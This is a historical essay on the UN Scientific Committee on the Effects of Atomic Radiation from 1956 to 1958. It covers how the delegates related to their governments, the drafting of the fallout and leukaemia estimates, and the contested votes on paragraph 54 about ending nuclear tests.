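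Some delegates' employers also had reason to stay on good terms with a foreign government. The Atomic Energy Commission's advisers heard in the same month that the United States had promised Brazil money towards a research reactor and had made nuclear power agreements with Australia and, in a more limited form, France. Belgium could have eight kilograms of highly enriched uranium, apparently as a political favour, while the others could have six. The Soviet Union had an atomic agreement with Czechoslovakia. There is no sign that any delegate changed a scientific judgement to secure a reactor. But the national atomic agencies handled these agreements, and a delegate from such an agency would have known that a quarrel with Washington or Moscow might endanger them.

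### What Warren reported to the Atomic Energy Commission

The minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission's biology advisers give the closest view of a delegate's relations with his own government. The advisers were outside scientists, mostly professors and physicians, who met with the Commission's staff every few months. Warren was their vice-chairman throughout his first two years as the American representative at the United Nations.

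Before the committee existed, the Commission sent someone to New York to help the American diplomats with the resolution. Howard Brown, of the Commission's staff, told the advisers that the diplomats had written to Strauss crediting this unnamed helper with making the committee's charter "more reasonable in scope" and technically sounder. His remark is in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Advisory Committee for Biology and Medicine* (1955), the minutes of a meeting held from 30 November to 2 December. Strauss attended and pointed out that all three people who had directed the biology division were present, including Warren, the first director.

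On 10 March 1956, four days before the United Nations committee first met, Warren was with the advisers in Idaho. He had just visited Japan, and he argued for helping the Japanese develop peaceful atomic energy. The more the United States did, he said, "the better will be our foothold in Asia", and the better its hope of meeting the Communist challenge there (Atomic Energy Commission, *Advisory Committee for Biology and Medicine*, 1956). He was talking about reactors and training, so the remark has no direct bearing on how he judged a dose estimate. But it shows that he took a side in the Cold War, and Lebedinsky would have been naive to think him neutral.

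A later set of Atomic Energy Commission minutes, also titled *Advisory Committee for Biology and Medicine* (1956), records that in late May Warren reported on the first session "in his capacity as United States Representative". He thought its most important result was an arrangement for receiving and distributing information. The delegates had finally agreed that all countries should get everything that any country submitted. He also expected pressure at the next session for regional laboratories that would take measurements and compare standards.

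Dunham then asked Warren what he would like from the biology division. Warren wanted the fallout data as it came in from the "shots", the nuclear explosions the United States was carrying out in the Pacific that month. He also wanted a study of the children of survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The study came from an American programme that the Atomic Energy Commission paid for and the National Academy of Sciences ran. Warren suggested sending the study to the United Nations as a release from the Academy.

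The Japanese had proposed publishing the study in Japan. After a long discussion, the advisers agreed on a joint release by the Japanese and the Academy, which would then go to the United Nations. Warren insisted above all that the report come out before any of the individual presentations. His suggestion to name the Academy was accurate, since its people had done the work, and a paper under its name would also meet less suspicion in New York than one from the agency that made the bombs. Dunham had worried about the politics of this research in a letter to the Academy's president the previous December, writing that if the Americans left Hiroshima, something bad might fill the vacuum, perhaps with "occasional tinges of red".

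Nobody in these conversations told Warren how to vote or which findings to accept. Dunham asked what he needed, and the tone is that of a colleague back from a conference. This is only mild evidence that he acted as a government-picked expert, because orders to a delegate at the United Nations would normally have come from the State Department rather than from these advisers.

Warren's remarks at a meeting in November 1956, shortly after the second session, give a fuller picture of his loyalties. He said that the session had started well and then "deteriorated rapidly", that the Soviet scientists had played down genetic effects and emphasized the nervous system, and that the delegates had spontaneously approved a motion praising the American contribution. Most of this is what a delegate would report to his side.

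The advisers then turned to James Neel and William Schull's study of the survivors' children. The Atomic Energy Commission was about to summarize it for Congress, and the wording mattered partly because the United Nations committee was considering the same problems. Bentley Glass, a geneticist, objected strongly to a summary that stressed the lack of genetic effects without further explanation. The study was inconclusive, so the failure to find damage did not show that there was none. Warren said it would be improper for the Commission to put its own interpretation on a competent investigator's work. He proposed printing the investigator's exact words, followed by a separate paragraph for the Commission's staff to state their own view.

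Here a scientist was defending a colleague's text against the agency he advised. Yet at the same meeting, the same people approved radiation limits for the area around the Nevada test site and recorded their opinion that weapons tests had to continue. They did so unanimously, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Minutes, 58th Meeting of A.E.C. Advisory Committee on Biology and Medicine* (1956). They also supported returning the people of Rongelap, one of the atolls contaminated by the Bravo test, to their homes. They said they worried that a second evacuation would turn world opinion against testing.

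Warren evidently believed both that his country needed to test bombs and that nobody should rewrite an investigator's results. Most of the time he could act on both beliefs. A sound finding that made testing look bad would have brought them into conflict, but the minutes do not record him facing that choice. A government that appoints a man with this career has little need to instruct him, because he already shares its main assumptions. Its choice of delegate can therefore achieve much of what instructions would, without leaving a record in telegrams.

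For the same reason, however, Warren's agreement was valuable. Atomic Energy Commission officials could put an outsider's warnings about fallout down to politics or ignorance, but they could not easily do so with the founding director of their own biology division. He knew the subject's history from the inside. The Commission's *Minutes, 64th Meeting of A.E.C. Advisory Committee on Biology and Medicine* (1957) records him recalling, in September 1957, how hard it had been in 1949 to defend the first research on strontium-90 to the government's budget office. He was then the committee's acting chairman, and the United Nations report was due in less than a year.

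Eisenbud's position was simpler, because he worked for the Commission. His New York office, which reported to Dunham's division until 1957, ran the laboratory that analysed fallout samples from around the world. He knew as much about the measurements as anyone in the American delegation, but disagreeing sharply with the Commission would have set him against his employer.

In November 1956 Failla, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers, said that the accepted limit for strontium-90 in the body might be too strict. But he thought it unwise for the Commission to propose a change, since people might question its motive. An international report could settle such questions with more credibility, although the Commission also employed several of the people writing it.

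### The British and Soviet delegations

On 17 April 1958 a Labour member of parliament asked Prime Minister Harold Macmillan who represented Britain on the committee. The reply, in Hansard's *Atomic Radiation United Nations Committee* (1958), named Pochin and Marley and gave their posts. The pairing resembles the American one, with a physician leading and a specialist from the atomic energy establishment accompanying him. Pochin's employer, the Medical Research Council, was publicly funded but had its own council and a tradition of scientific independence. Marley's laboratory at Harwell belonged to the Atomic Energy Authority, which then also designed Britain's bombs at another site.

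In a parliamentary answer, Macmillan called the committee one "on which we are represented". He spoke of its progress as something he had heard about, and said that the report had to be complete before anyone could publish it. This distance may simply have suited him, since Britain exploded a hydrogen bomb over Christmas Island eleven days later. His answer would hardly have mentioned instructions to Britain's representatives even if there were any.

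In one known case, British scientists worked with the Americans outside the United Nations. In 1956 Dunham addressed the council of NATO, the western military alliance, on the American Academy's radiation report. At the same meeting, W. V. Mayneord, a medical physicist who also served in the British delegation to the United Nations committee, informally reviewed the British report. Dunham found no serious disagreement between the two reports. The western scientists could therefore compare their national positions in front of their military allies, an opportunity the Indians, Egyptians and Swedes did not have. This suggests the British and Americans were close, but it is little evidence of whether London told Mayneord or Pochin what to accept.

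The public record contains nothing like the Washington minutes for the Soviet delegation. Lebedinsky's institute was a state body that studied radiation injury, partly for the Soviet nuclear industry, and Soviet scientists could not travel abroad without official permission. Moscow could therefore control him, but this evidence does not show what he reported when he came home, who read it, or whether anyone told him what position to take on leukaemia.

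Warren's remark about the Soviet emphasis on the nervous system illustrates the difficulty. Lebedinsky was a physiologist of the nervous system and may have stressed it because he knew it best. Classical genetics was also politically suspect in the Soviet Union, so a prudent scientist might have avoided it without orders. Or Moscow may have instructed him. Warren's remark fits all three explanations, and it is only a rival's summary of what he heard.

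It is much easier to believe that the Soviet delegate was following instructions on ending nuclear tests, because the Soviet proposal of June 1958 matched his government's policy. The Americans also spoke for their government on political subjects. That same month, when the Secretary-General wanted to make the committee permanent, Warren told him that its future work should be deliberative rather than operational, a question that radiation measurements could not settle. A reasonable guess is that Warren and his Soviet counterpart acted more like government-picked experts when discussing doses and effects, and more like instructed delegates when discussing tests and the committee's future. The evidence for this is much weaker for the Soviet delegate than for Warren.

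### The body that chose individuals

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) chose its members differently. Its predecessor began in the 1920s as an offshoot of the international congresses of radiology. It had no formal rules and was active for only a day at each congress. According to the ICRP's own history, national governments often put undue pressure on it over its members' nationalities. After the Second World War, the American physicist Lauriston Taylor drafted rules under which the Commission would select members for their expertise rather than their nationality and seek a balance of specialities. National delegations to the radiology congress could propose names, but the Commission made the choice.

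Failla, who worried that the United Nations committee might become political, was a member of this international body. In May 1956 he told the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers that the international body was definitely not political and "is not likely to become such". Warren agreed that the two bodies had separate jobs. Failla was right that governments could use the seats that belonged to them. His confidence in the international body is harder to share fully, because he chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers while he served on it. An expert who serves in a personal capacity is free from instructions but still has the same employer and professional background.

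The two bodies also shared some of their most important members. Sievert represented Sweden on the United Nations committee and in 1956 became chairman of the International Commission, where he represented nobody. Pochin later chaired the Commission as well. Each man presumably held the same scientific views in both bodies, but his agreement had a government behind it only in the United Nations committee.

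Independence made it harder for the International Commission to get its work done. In 1953 none of the members of one sub-committee managed to attend its meeting in Copenhagen, and the Commission merged that group with another. The Commission had taken on far more work than its members could do. By contrast, a government that wanted to be heard at the United Nations had reason to pay for travel, send an alternate when its scientist was busy and assign a laboratory to work on the next paper.

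Because the ICRP chose individuals, it avoided the quarrel over which governments to recognize. L. X. Wei, a radiation scientist from Beijing, served on one of its committees in the 1981–1985 term, before the People's Republic of China joined UNSCEAR in 1986. The ICRP gained a Chinese specialist's knowledge, but Wei's agreement to a text did not commit the Chinese government.

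## Drafting findings that both blocs could accept

The committee first met in March 1956 and had to report by 1 July 1958. It met five times in that period, always behind closed doors. In the Operations Coordinating Board's *Briefing Note re Status Report Item 24.b* (1956), an internal memorandum from the opening day, American officials noted that the meetings were closed but still expected "the usual political maneuvering" over China's absence. Secrecy kept out the press, but governments followed the drafting closely. In May 1958 Lodge, the American ambassador, was quoting figures from the current draft to Washington.

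### From questionnaire to agreed text

On 9 April 1956 the United Nations sent governments a list of questions. New Zealand's answer is an example of what a small country could offer. Its scientists had sampled the air in Wellington since 1953 and found only radon, and in May 1956 they began catching fallout on sticky paper to measure its radioactivity. The Soviet Union reported strontium fallout on its territory up to the end of 1955. It later added a study of contamination around Leningrad, with readings from the river Neva, the sea and the water supply. Soviet scientists used American calculations of how quickly bomb debris decays in that study.

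Other answers came from international organizations. The World Meteorological Organization advised on sampling air and rain, and the World Health Organization's study group on heredity answered a question from the committee. Nobody had good figures for the radiation patients received from X-rays, so the committee asked the ICRP and its sister commission on radiological units to study the matter. Lauriston Taylor described the commissions' two reports at a 1962 congressional hearing, published as *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout*.

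The numbered papers eventually reached at least 199, and UNSCEAR's *List of reports submitted to the Committee* (1958) takes up 22 pages of the printed volume. All this had to be reduced to a few tables, which delegates with laboratories to run at home could not do in five meetings. Warren thought that one of the most important results of the second session, in October 1956, was a permanent secretariat with its own staff. Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, lists Ray Appleyard of Britain as its first secretary, from 1956 to 1961. Appleyard, whose job involved much of the committee's work but no vote, later called his memoir of the committee's birth "the midwife's tale".

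The staff did calculations as well as paperwork. They wrote the United Nations' *An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (1958) with a group of the committee's experts, and collected unpublished figures for it from specialists. The meteorologist Lester Machta supplied figures on fallout, and the British physicist F. W. Spiers supplied figures on radiation inside bone.

Delegations also drafted chapters. The Soviet delegation submitted at least three drafts: one of "chapter F", one of a chapter on genetic effects, and one of the conclusions and recommendations. Judging by their numbers in the series, the last two date from around the fourth session, in early 1958. Chapter F probably became the report's sixth annex, *Fundamental radiobiology* (1958).

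Letting the Soviet scientists write a first draft on basic radiobiology was sensible because the subject matters to everyone in the field but does not by itself produce an estimate of deaths from bomb tests. A delegation that has drafted part of a report also finds it harder to disown it. Once the Soviet views were on paper, the other delegates could argue about particular sentences instead of guessing at motives.

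The fifth session lasted only from 9 to 13 June 1958. Sievert told the First Committee that December that the members had adopted the scientific parts unanimously and differed mainly over paragraph 54, which dealt with stopping the tests (United Nations, 1958). He credited the harmony to keeping the discussions strictly scientific. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the delegates had also discussed science at the October 1956 session, which went badly.

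### Genes and the nervous system

Warren complained, among other things, that the Soviet delegates at the October 1956 session preferred the nervous system to genetics. Much of the session was about heredity, including the American and British national reports of that June. The American report proposed a maximum dose to the reproductive organs up to age 30, for workers and for the whole population, according to a later American government report published by the EPA (2015). The delegates thought both reports' recommendations were desirable but impractical.

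Most Western geneticists agreed on the underlying science. The British report stated that there is no safe dose for mutations and that the damage accumulates and cannot be repaired. AALCO, an organization through which Asian and African governments consult on law, reprinted these passages.

Soviet scientists had reason to be wary of this subject. In 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with Stalin's backing, made his rejection of the gene official doctrine in Soviet biology. Geneticists lost their posts, and some had already died in prison. In 1950 the authorities told physiologists to follow Ivan Pavlov, who had explained much of the body's behaviour through reflexes and the brain. A Soviet physiologist who had built a career under these rules would naturally look for radiation damage in the nervous system.

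The Soviet papers on the subject contained real experiments. In one, Grigorev reported that gamma rays reduced the electrical activity of the human brain, contrary to work by Eldred and Trowbridge that had found no effect in monkeys. In another experiment, on dogs with electrodes implanted in their heads, brain waves weakened within five minutes of an injection of radioactive phosphorus at 0.09 millicuries per kilogram of body weight. At higher doses, general radiation sickness probably caused part of the change.

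If these results were right, the brain reacted to radiation very quickly, and that deserved study. But a weaker brain wave is not necessarily an injury, and scientists could not use the experiments to estimate how many people fallout would harm. They could make such an estimate from genetics, though it was uncertain.

Soviet restrictions on genetics were loosening by 1956. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy that year, and the geneticist Nikolai Dubinin got a laboratory for radiation genetics. The CIA judged that Soviet radiobiology was mediocre until 1957–58, when it improved, partly through close study of Western work, and attempts to confine research to Pavlov's methods ended. American intelligence officers were not neutral judges of Soviet science, but the committee's own papers also suggest an improvement. The Soviet delegation, which Warren had accused of neglecting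 heredity, later submitted its own draft chapter on the subject.

UNSCEAR's *Genetic effects of radiation* (1958) is a separate six-page chapter of the printed report. Damage to the nervous system has no chapter of its own because it occurs in the exposed person and therefore belongs with the somatic effects. UNSCEAR's *Somatic effects of radiation* (1958) covers all of those effects, including leukaemia and other cancers, in eight pages.

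The Soviet government also had a political reason to accept genetics. It wanted nuclear tests to stop, and the best scientific argument against them was that even a tiny dose causes mutations. A Soviet delegate who followed Lysenko would have had to give up that argument. In December 1958 the Soviet representative Valerian Zorin told the First Committee that even the smallest dose caused genetic damage, citing UNSCEAR's report, although Lysenko was by then regaining favour in Moscow. The scientific thaw and the campaign against testing both pushed the Soviet delegation towards the Western view of heredity, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

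### The drafting devices

Many disagreements remained, and the drafters used several devices to keep them from blocking the text.

**Separating measurement from interpretation.** UNSCEAR's *Physical data* (1958) is a nine-page chapter placed before the chapters on injury, which let delegates agree on doses first. Soviet laboratories found an average of 2.3 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium in the bones of children in the Moscow district in the second half of 1957. Using figures from Swedish and British specialists, the secretariat estimated in a working paper that each such picocurie gave the bone marrow a dose of about 0.6 millirem a year. A millirem is a thousandth of a rem, a unit of dose that allows for the differing effects of different kinds of radiation. The Moscow children were therefore receiving about 1.4 millirem a year from strontium-90, compared with roughly 100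 from natural sources. Soviet and American scientists could agree on these figures without agreeing on whether such a small dose from strontium could cause leukaemia.

American scientists had found a similar split between facts and conclusions at home. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Biological Hazards of Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1957) tried to reconcile experts who seemed to disagree about fallout. It said that people could legitimately reach apparently conflicting conclusions about the size of the hazard.

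Delegates also disagreed about measurements. Arthur Lall of India told the First Committee that countries in the northern latitudes, where most of the strontium fell, had reported considerably different strontium values. He also thought that the data came from too few countries to yield a world average. More sampling could settle disputes like these, but it could not establish whether there is a threshold dose below which radiation does not cause leukaemia.

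The evidence on leukaemia came from people who had received large doses of radiation. The British report counted 91 proven and 14 suspected cases among the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where about 25 would have been normal. It also found 38 cases among 13,000 to 14,000 patients treated with X-rays for a disease of the spine, about ten times the usual rate. The report drew no firm conclusion about small doses over many years because there was too little evidence.

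The drafters therefore considered leukaemia twice, once assuming that the risk was proportional to the dose and once assuming a threshold, which might lie anywhere up to 400 rem. They said they had chosen these two assumptions because they gave extreme results, not because they were the most likely.

Even if radiation were harmless below some threshold dose, the tests might still have been harmful. If testing continued indefinitely at the average rate of 1954–1958, people who got most of their calcium from rice, which brings more strontium into the body than milk does, would eventually receive an average lifetime dose to the marrow of 6.8 rem. Cells in the worst places might receive ten times as much, or 68 rem. Even those cells would be safe if the threshold were 400 rem, but not if it were 50 rem.

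The drafters could not predict whether governments would stop testing, so they calculated the doses for both cases. For people on a milk diet, the highest average lifetime dose to the marrow from fallout would be 83 millirem if the tests ended in 1958, and 1,130 millirem if they continued indefinitely at the 1954–1958 rate. The drafters made no recommendation with these figures, but readers could work out from them what an end to testing would achieve.

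In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*, a secret message of May 1958, Lodge listed the draft's ranges of estimates for continued testing. The highest estimate was 15 times the lowest for leukaemia, 28 times for bone tumours, and 120 times for major genetic defects.

With ranges this wide, the delegates did not have to argue over the best single value, and neither bloc had to give up the figure it preferred. But a government official could learn little from them about how dangerous fallout was. The ranges also left out some of the uncertainty. The working paper uses one value for the speed at which strontium leaves the stratosphere, although the experts' estimates differed almost threefold. It also assumes that the risk of leukaemia ends 15 years after exposure. If the risk lasted for life, the number of cases would more than double.

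**Stating ignorance.** In paragraph 57 of the last chapter, the committee warned that any attempt to evaluate the effects of radiation could produce "only tentative estimates" with wide margins of uncertainty. The working paper more bluntly described its results as "numbers that cannot be ruled out on the basis of present knowledge", rather than the expected outcome or even a likely one. Both blocs could accept this claim because it was weak. Even a delegate who thought the true number was zero could admit that nobody had excluded a larger one.

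Accounts from outside the committee sometimes left out these caveats. For example, the American report on the EPA's site refers to the 1958 volume's "predictions" of exposure from weapons tests.

The warning proved useful within six months. In December 1958 Sievert told the First Committee that new research cast doubt on whether mutations remain proportional to dose when people receive very little radiation over a long time. He probably meant William Russell's experiments on mice at Oak Ridge, which were published two weeks later. Russell found that a dose spread over weeks caused fewer mutations than the same dose given within minutes. If the committee had stated the proportional rule as settled, it would have had to retract one of its main genetic assumptions almost immediately. Instead, Sievert could present the new results as a reason to continue the work.

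The committee sometimes postponed a decision, as it did with the working paper. The secretariat finished the paper just before the fifth session, too late for the committee to study and accept it. The committee decided to release it as a document of scientific interest rather than reject it or delay the report. The United Nations recorded that the Secretary-General distributed it with the report. The paper added up all the future exposure that a year of tests makes unavoidable, an approach the committee adopted in its 1962 report.

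Carbon-14 is an example of what postponement could leave out. Nuclear explosions create this radioactive form of carbon, which enters all living things and has a half-life of about 5,600 years. The working paper estimated that the tests up to 1958 would give the reproductive organs 40 to 80 millirem from carbon-14 over thousands of years, and 27 millirem from other fallout. It treated a dose so far in the future as hard to compare with one received within a lifetime, and so left carbon-14 out of its table of injuries. The reason was respectable, but the table omitted what might be the largest dose of all. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, published an article that same year on the harm that carbon-14 from tests would do.

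### One year of tests, worked through

In chapter VII the committee combined the physical and biological findings into estimates of how many people radiation might harm. Lall said that no international document had done this before. The working paper used largely the same assumptions as the report's annex on fallout and set out each step. It estimated how many people one year of tests would eventually harm if the tests continued at the average rate of 1954–1958.

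For leukaemia, they assumed that one rem to the whole marrow causes 1.5 extra cases a year per million people for 15 years, or about 23 cases in all. If everyone in the world lived on a milk diet, one year of tests would eventually give the average person about 12 millirem. For a world population of three billion, the sum is:

0.012 rem × 23 cases per million people per rem × 3,000 million people ≈ 830 cases

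The paper gives 820; the difference is due to rounding. For a rice diet, the dose is 73 millirem and the paper's estimate is 4,920 cases. Since people eat both, the number of cases under these assumptions lies between the two estimates.

The genetic calculation depends on the "doubling dose". This is the dose that would eventually double the number of births with serious defects from mutation, if everyone received it before having children. The authors put it between 10 and 100 rem, and assumed that natural mutation already affected between 1 and 4 percent of births. In their simplified population everybody has children at 30 and dies at 70, so only the radiation received in the first 30 of those 70 years matters. The number of genetic injuries per person per rem is then:

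- at the low end, 30/70 × 0.01 ÷ 100, or 43 per million;
- at the high end, 30/70 × 0.04 ÷ 10, or about 1,710 per million.

One year of tests would give the reproductive organs a dose of 5.3 millirem. This dose was multiplied by a population of five billion and by each of these rates in turn.

| Possible total cases, assuming no threshold | From one year of natural radiation | From one year of tests |
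|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, if everyone lived on milk | 6,800 | 820 |
| Leukaemia, if everyone lived on rice | 6,800 | 4,920 |
| Major genetic effects, low estimate | 21,500 | 1,140 |
| Major genetic effects, high estimate | 860,000 | 45,600 |

The high genetic estimate is 40 times the low one, but in both estimates the tests cause 5.3 percent as many cases as natural radiation does. The uncertain biology affects the figures for tests and natural radiation equally, so it cancels out when one is divided by the other. This ratio was therefore much more certain than the number of victims.

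Both sides in the old dispute over natural radiation could find support in the same rows. The testing states could cite the small percentage, while their opponents could point to the 45,600 possible cases for every year of explosions.

### Zorin's 3,750,000 cases

Lodge had warned in May that other countries might take the estimates out of context for political reasons. On 5 December Zorin told the First Committee that, according to the scientific committee's findings, continued testing at the present rate could cause 3,750,000 cases of leukaemia, bone cancer and serious genetic damage within one generation.

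The report gave estimates of cases per year, so somebody on the Soviet side must have multiplied them. The drafters counted a generation as 30 years, which makes Zorin's figure equal to 125,000 cases a year. The figures in Lodge's telegram allow a check:

| If tests continue | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, per year | 2,000 | 30,000 |
| Bone tumours, per year | 6,000 | 170,000 |
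| Major genetic defects, per year | 1,000 | 120,000 |
| All three, per year | 9,000 | 320,000 |
| All three, over 30 years | 270,000 | 9,600,000 |

Zorin's number falls inside the range, at about 40 percent of the maximum and 14 times the minimum. The highest estimates for leukaemia and genetic defects add up to 150,000 a year, which over 25 years gives exactly his figure of 3,750,000. The Soviet delegation may have calculated it this way, but that would mean Zorin listed bone cancer without counting it and used a shorter generation than the drafters did. With numbers this round, the match could also be a coincidence. Lodge called the figures tentative, and the committee still had a month to change them.

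The working paper provides a second check on Zorin's total. If tests continue long enough for fallout to level off, the number of new cases each year equals the number that one year of tests eventually causes. The paper's highest estimates for leukaemia and genetic effects add up to about 50,500 cases a year, or 1.5 million over 30 years. It describes the yearly estimates in the report's annex as not far from its own. Bone tumours would have to account for the other 2.2 million cases in Zorin's total, about 74,000 a year. The May draft allowed for that many, but its lowest estimate was much lower.

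The phrase "within a single generation" is also misleading. The annex dealt with the most heavily exposed generation, which would live decades later if testing continued. Because strontium and caesium build up slowly, the highest 30-year dose to the reproductive organs would have reached only about 61 percent of its final level after another 30 years of tests at the 1954–1958 rate. People alive in 1958 would therefore have suffered fewer injuries than a simple multiplication suggests.

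So the May estimates support Zorin's figure as a possible outcome under pessimistic assumptions, if there is no threshold for leukaemia or bone cancer, but not as a finding of the committee. A speaker who wanted a reassuring number could have taken 270,000 from the same table by the same method. Barco, who spoke for the United States that morning, cited the table of doses and the wide margins of uncertainty but gave no number of cases.

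## Recording disagreement in the votes of June 1958

The estimates of injuries in chapter VII raised the awkward question of whether the committee should say anything about stopping the tests. The delegates dealt with it in the chapter's paragraph 54. Their fifth session opened in New York on Monday, 9 June 1958. By Friday they had voted down a Soviet text and an Indian text for the paragraph, adopted the whole report unanimously and sent it to the Secretary-General.

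### Washington and the Belgian draft

American diplomats had been worrying about the report for weeks. In early May, Lodge complained in the US Mission to the UN's *Telegram 1259 From USUN* that a policy of "always belittling hazards" had let the Soviet Union portray the United States as an apologist for fallout. He urged Washington to publish its fallout data promptly and to back the committee's scientific conclusions in full. He thought that calling the danger "negligible" now did more harm than good.

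At least one State Department official, Spiegel, was unconvinced by Lodge's message. In an internal comment on it, *Memorandum for the Files*, Spiegel defended "negligible" as an accurate word and saw no need for a change of posture. Spiegel thought the report should cause few difficulties, because its facts and conclusions resembled those of the American and British studies of 1956, and knew of nobody who had suggested not backing it. Spiegel and Lodge disagreed about how to talk to the public, but both were ready to accept the science.

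Lodge was more worried about paragraph 54. Later in May he told the U.S. State Department he understood that it considered a Belgian draft of the paragraph the "best obtainable under circumstances in committee". The committee adopted nearly the same words he quoted from that draft, so the department had read and accepted the core of the paragraph about a month before the American scientist voted on it. This was closer supervision than anything in Warren's conversations with the Atomic Energy Commission, and it concerned a passage that touched on weapons policy.

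Lodge expected people to read the Belgian wording as a call to suspend tests. If the American government was moving towards a suspension anyway, he wanted it to announce the new policy before the report came out. Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests on 22 August, twelve days after the report's release. A conference of experts in Geneva had just concluded that a system for detecting tests was feasible, so the timing is poor evidence that the report prompted his offer.

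### How the fifteen states voted

The Soviet delegation proposed a text for paragraph 54 in which the committee would call for an "immediate cessation of test explosions of nuclear weapons". The Indian draft stated that nuclear tests were at the time the main source of the rise in worldwide contamination, but did not call for them to stop. The committee rejected both and recorded the votes in footnotes to its report. *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health*, a New Zealand Press Association story sent from New York on the day of publication, lists how each state voted. The United Arab Republic, which Egypt and Syria had formed that February, held Egypt's seat.

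| State | Defence ties in 1955 | Soviet draft: stop tests at once | Indian draft: tests are the main source of rising contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | United States | Against | Against |
| Australia | United States | Against | Against |
| Belgium | United States | Abstained | Abstained |
| Brazil | United States | Against | For |
| Canada | United States | Against | Abstained |
| France | United States | Against | For |
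| Japan | United States | Against | For |
| Mexico | United States | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | United States | Against | Against |
| United States | – | Against | For |
| Czechoslovakia | Soviet Union | For | Abstained |
| Soviet Union | – | For | Abstained |
| India | Neither | Abstained | For |
| Sweden | Neither | Against | Against |
| United Arab Republic | Neither | For | Abstained |
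| **For / against / abstained** | | **3 / 10 / 2** | **5 / 5 / 5** |

The table is based on a press agency's summary of the footnotes. The summary accounts for all fifteen members in both votes. However, the agency could have made a mistake, and the votes on the Indian draft are surprising.

The vote on the Soviet draft closely followed bloc lines. Nine of the ten states on the American side opposed it and the tenth, Belgium, abstained. Both communist members voted for it. The three states outside the alliances each voted differently.

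The United States voted for the Indian draft, but only three of the nine allies did the same, while four voted against the draft and two abstained. The three powers that had tested hydrogen bombs also split, as Britain voted against the draft and the Soviet Union abstained. Mexico, whose seat India had requested in 1955, also voted against it.

Under the Assembly's rules for committees, a tie defeats a proposal and abstentions do not count. One more vote would therefore have carried the Indian draft, and the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia or the United Arab Republic could have supplied it. The Soviet Union had wanted since 1955 to single out test explosions as a source of radiation, yet its delegate did not vote for a sentence that did so. Perhaps he feared that a statement of fact would replace the demand he wanted. He may also have disliked that the sentence applied equally to Soviet and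 American explosions.

The American vote is almost as puzzling. Washington had little to lose by supporting the sentence if it intended to back the committee's science anyway, and doing so was consistent with the candour that Lodge had recommended. It is unclear whether anyone instructed Warren on this vote.

Britain had a more obvious reason to be careful, because it was in the middle of a series of hydrogen bomb tests. According to Hansard, a Labour member of parliament had pressed Macmillan in April to hurry the report because of "the dangers of increasing radioactivity from nuclear tests". The Indian sentence would have been useful to the government's critics in the House of Commons. This does not explain why Argentina and Mexico, which tested no nuclear weapons, also voted against the sentence.

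### The paragraph that the committee adopted

In paragraph 54 the committee describes contamination from nuclear explosions as "a growing increment to world-wide radiation levels". It says this involves "new and largely unknown hazards" to present and future populations, and that the people exposed cannot control these hazards. It concludes that human health will benefit from all steps to minimize the irradiation of human populations, including avoiding unnecessary exposure in medicine and industry and ending the contamination of the environment by nuclear explosions. The committee notes that controlling these sources involves "national and international decisions which lie outside the scope of its work".

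Read strictly, this is a technical finding about health and contains no recommendation to stop testing. A government could accept it in full and still decide that its weapons were worth some harm. Lodge had considered the argument that defending the West justified some danger from radiation, but doubted it would persuade many people.

The wording also leaves governments some choice about how to end the contamination. The Soviet draft covered all test explosions, whereas the adopted text covers only the contamination they cause. A state could avoid most of that contamination by testing underground, as the United States first did in September 1957. Lodge also expected to be able to say that the United States was developing bombs that would not contaminate the environment. This defence was weak because even a "clean" bomb produces carbon-14 in the air, and Lodge had already warned that the Soviet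 Union was using this fact as a "propaganda answer". The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which still allowed underground tests, is much closer to the adopted paragraph than to the Soviet draft.

The committee nevertheless took a stricter position on nuclear explosions than on medicine and industry. It wrote that avoiding "unnecessary" exposure in medicine and industry would benefit health, but it did not apply the word "unnecessary" to contamination from explosions. The difference is reasonable, because an X-ray may help the patient who receives the dose, whereas fallout did not benefit the fishermen exposed to it near Bikini.

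Few newspaper readers would have noticed these distinctions. The New Zealand Press Association interpreted the committee's statement as Lodge had predicted. Its story opened by reporting that, according to the committee, stopping nuclear explosions would benefit human health. Both that sentence and the headline omitted the word "contamination".

### How a contested paragraph fits in a unanimous report

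While a report is still a draft, a delegation can propose different wording for a paragraph, and a majority chooses between the versions. The delegation later decides separately whether to accept the report as a whole. The Soviet delegation lost the vote on its wording for paragraph 54 but then accepted the report. The report was therefore unanimous as a whole, though not in every sentence. In the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 1011th Meeting* (1958), the minutes of 5 December, Zorin described paragraph 54 as "adopted by the majority".

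The footnotes made the second decision easier. If the committee had printed only the winning text, a Soviet vote for the report might have looked like a retreat from the demand to end tests. Because the rejected draft and the names of its supporters appeared on the same page, the Soviet delegation could accept the report and still show that it had asked for more, while the majority kept its preferred wording.

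The report contains a fairly strong statement on nuclear tests because the delegates allowed a recorded dissent. If they had instead negotiated until all fifteen members could accept every sentence, any one member could have blocked a reference to nuclear explosions, and the simplest solution would have been to omit it.

Recording disagreement this way had drawbacks. As the press agency describes them, the footnotes give the proposals and the votes but no reasons, so a reader cannot learn from them why Sweden opposed a sentence that the United States supported. Publishing votes by country also exposes each scientist to questions at home. A representative who would privately support a rival's wording may hesitate if the foreign ministry will read about it two months later.

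### Sievert's explanation

In the December debate, Sievert said that the split over paragraph 54 mainly concerned how to interpret the committee's terms of reference and did not impair the committee's unanimity on the science.

This is convincing for the Soviet draft, because the Assembly had given the committee no task concerning weapons. A scientist could believe that tests were harmful, and even want them to stop, but still think that a committee on radiation should not demand it.

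India's conduct supports this reading. In the First Committee that autumn, India proposed a resolution calling for the immediate cessation of tests. It withdrew the resolution after other delegations voted 36 to 26, with 19 abstentions, to delete the call, as the US Mission to the UN (1958) reported on 1 November. Yet in June India had abstained on a similar call in the scientific committee. The simplest explanation is that India thought the demand belonged in a political body.

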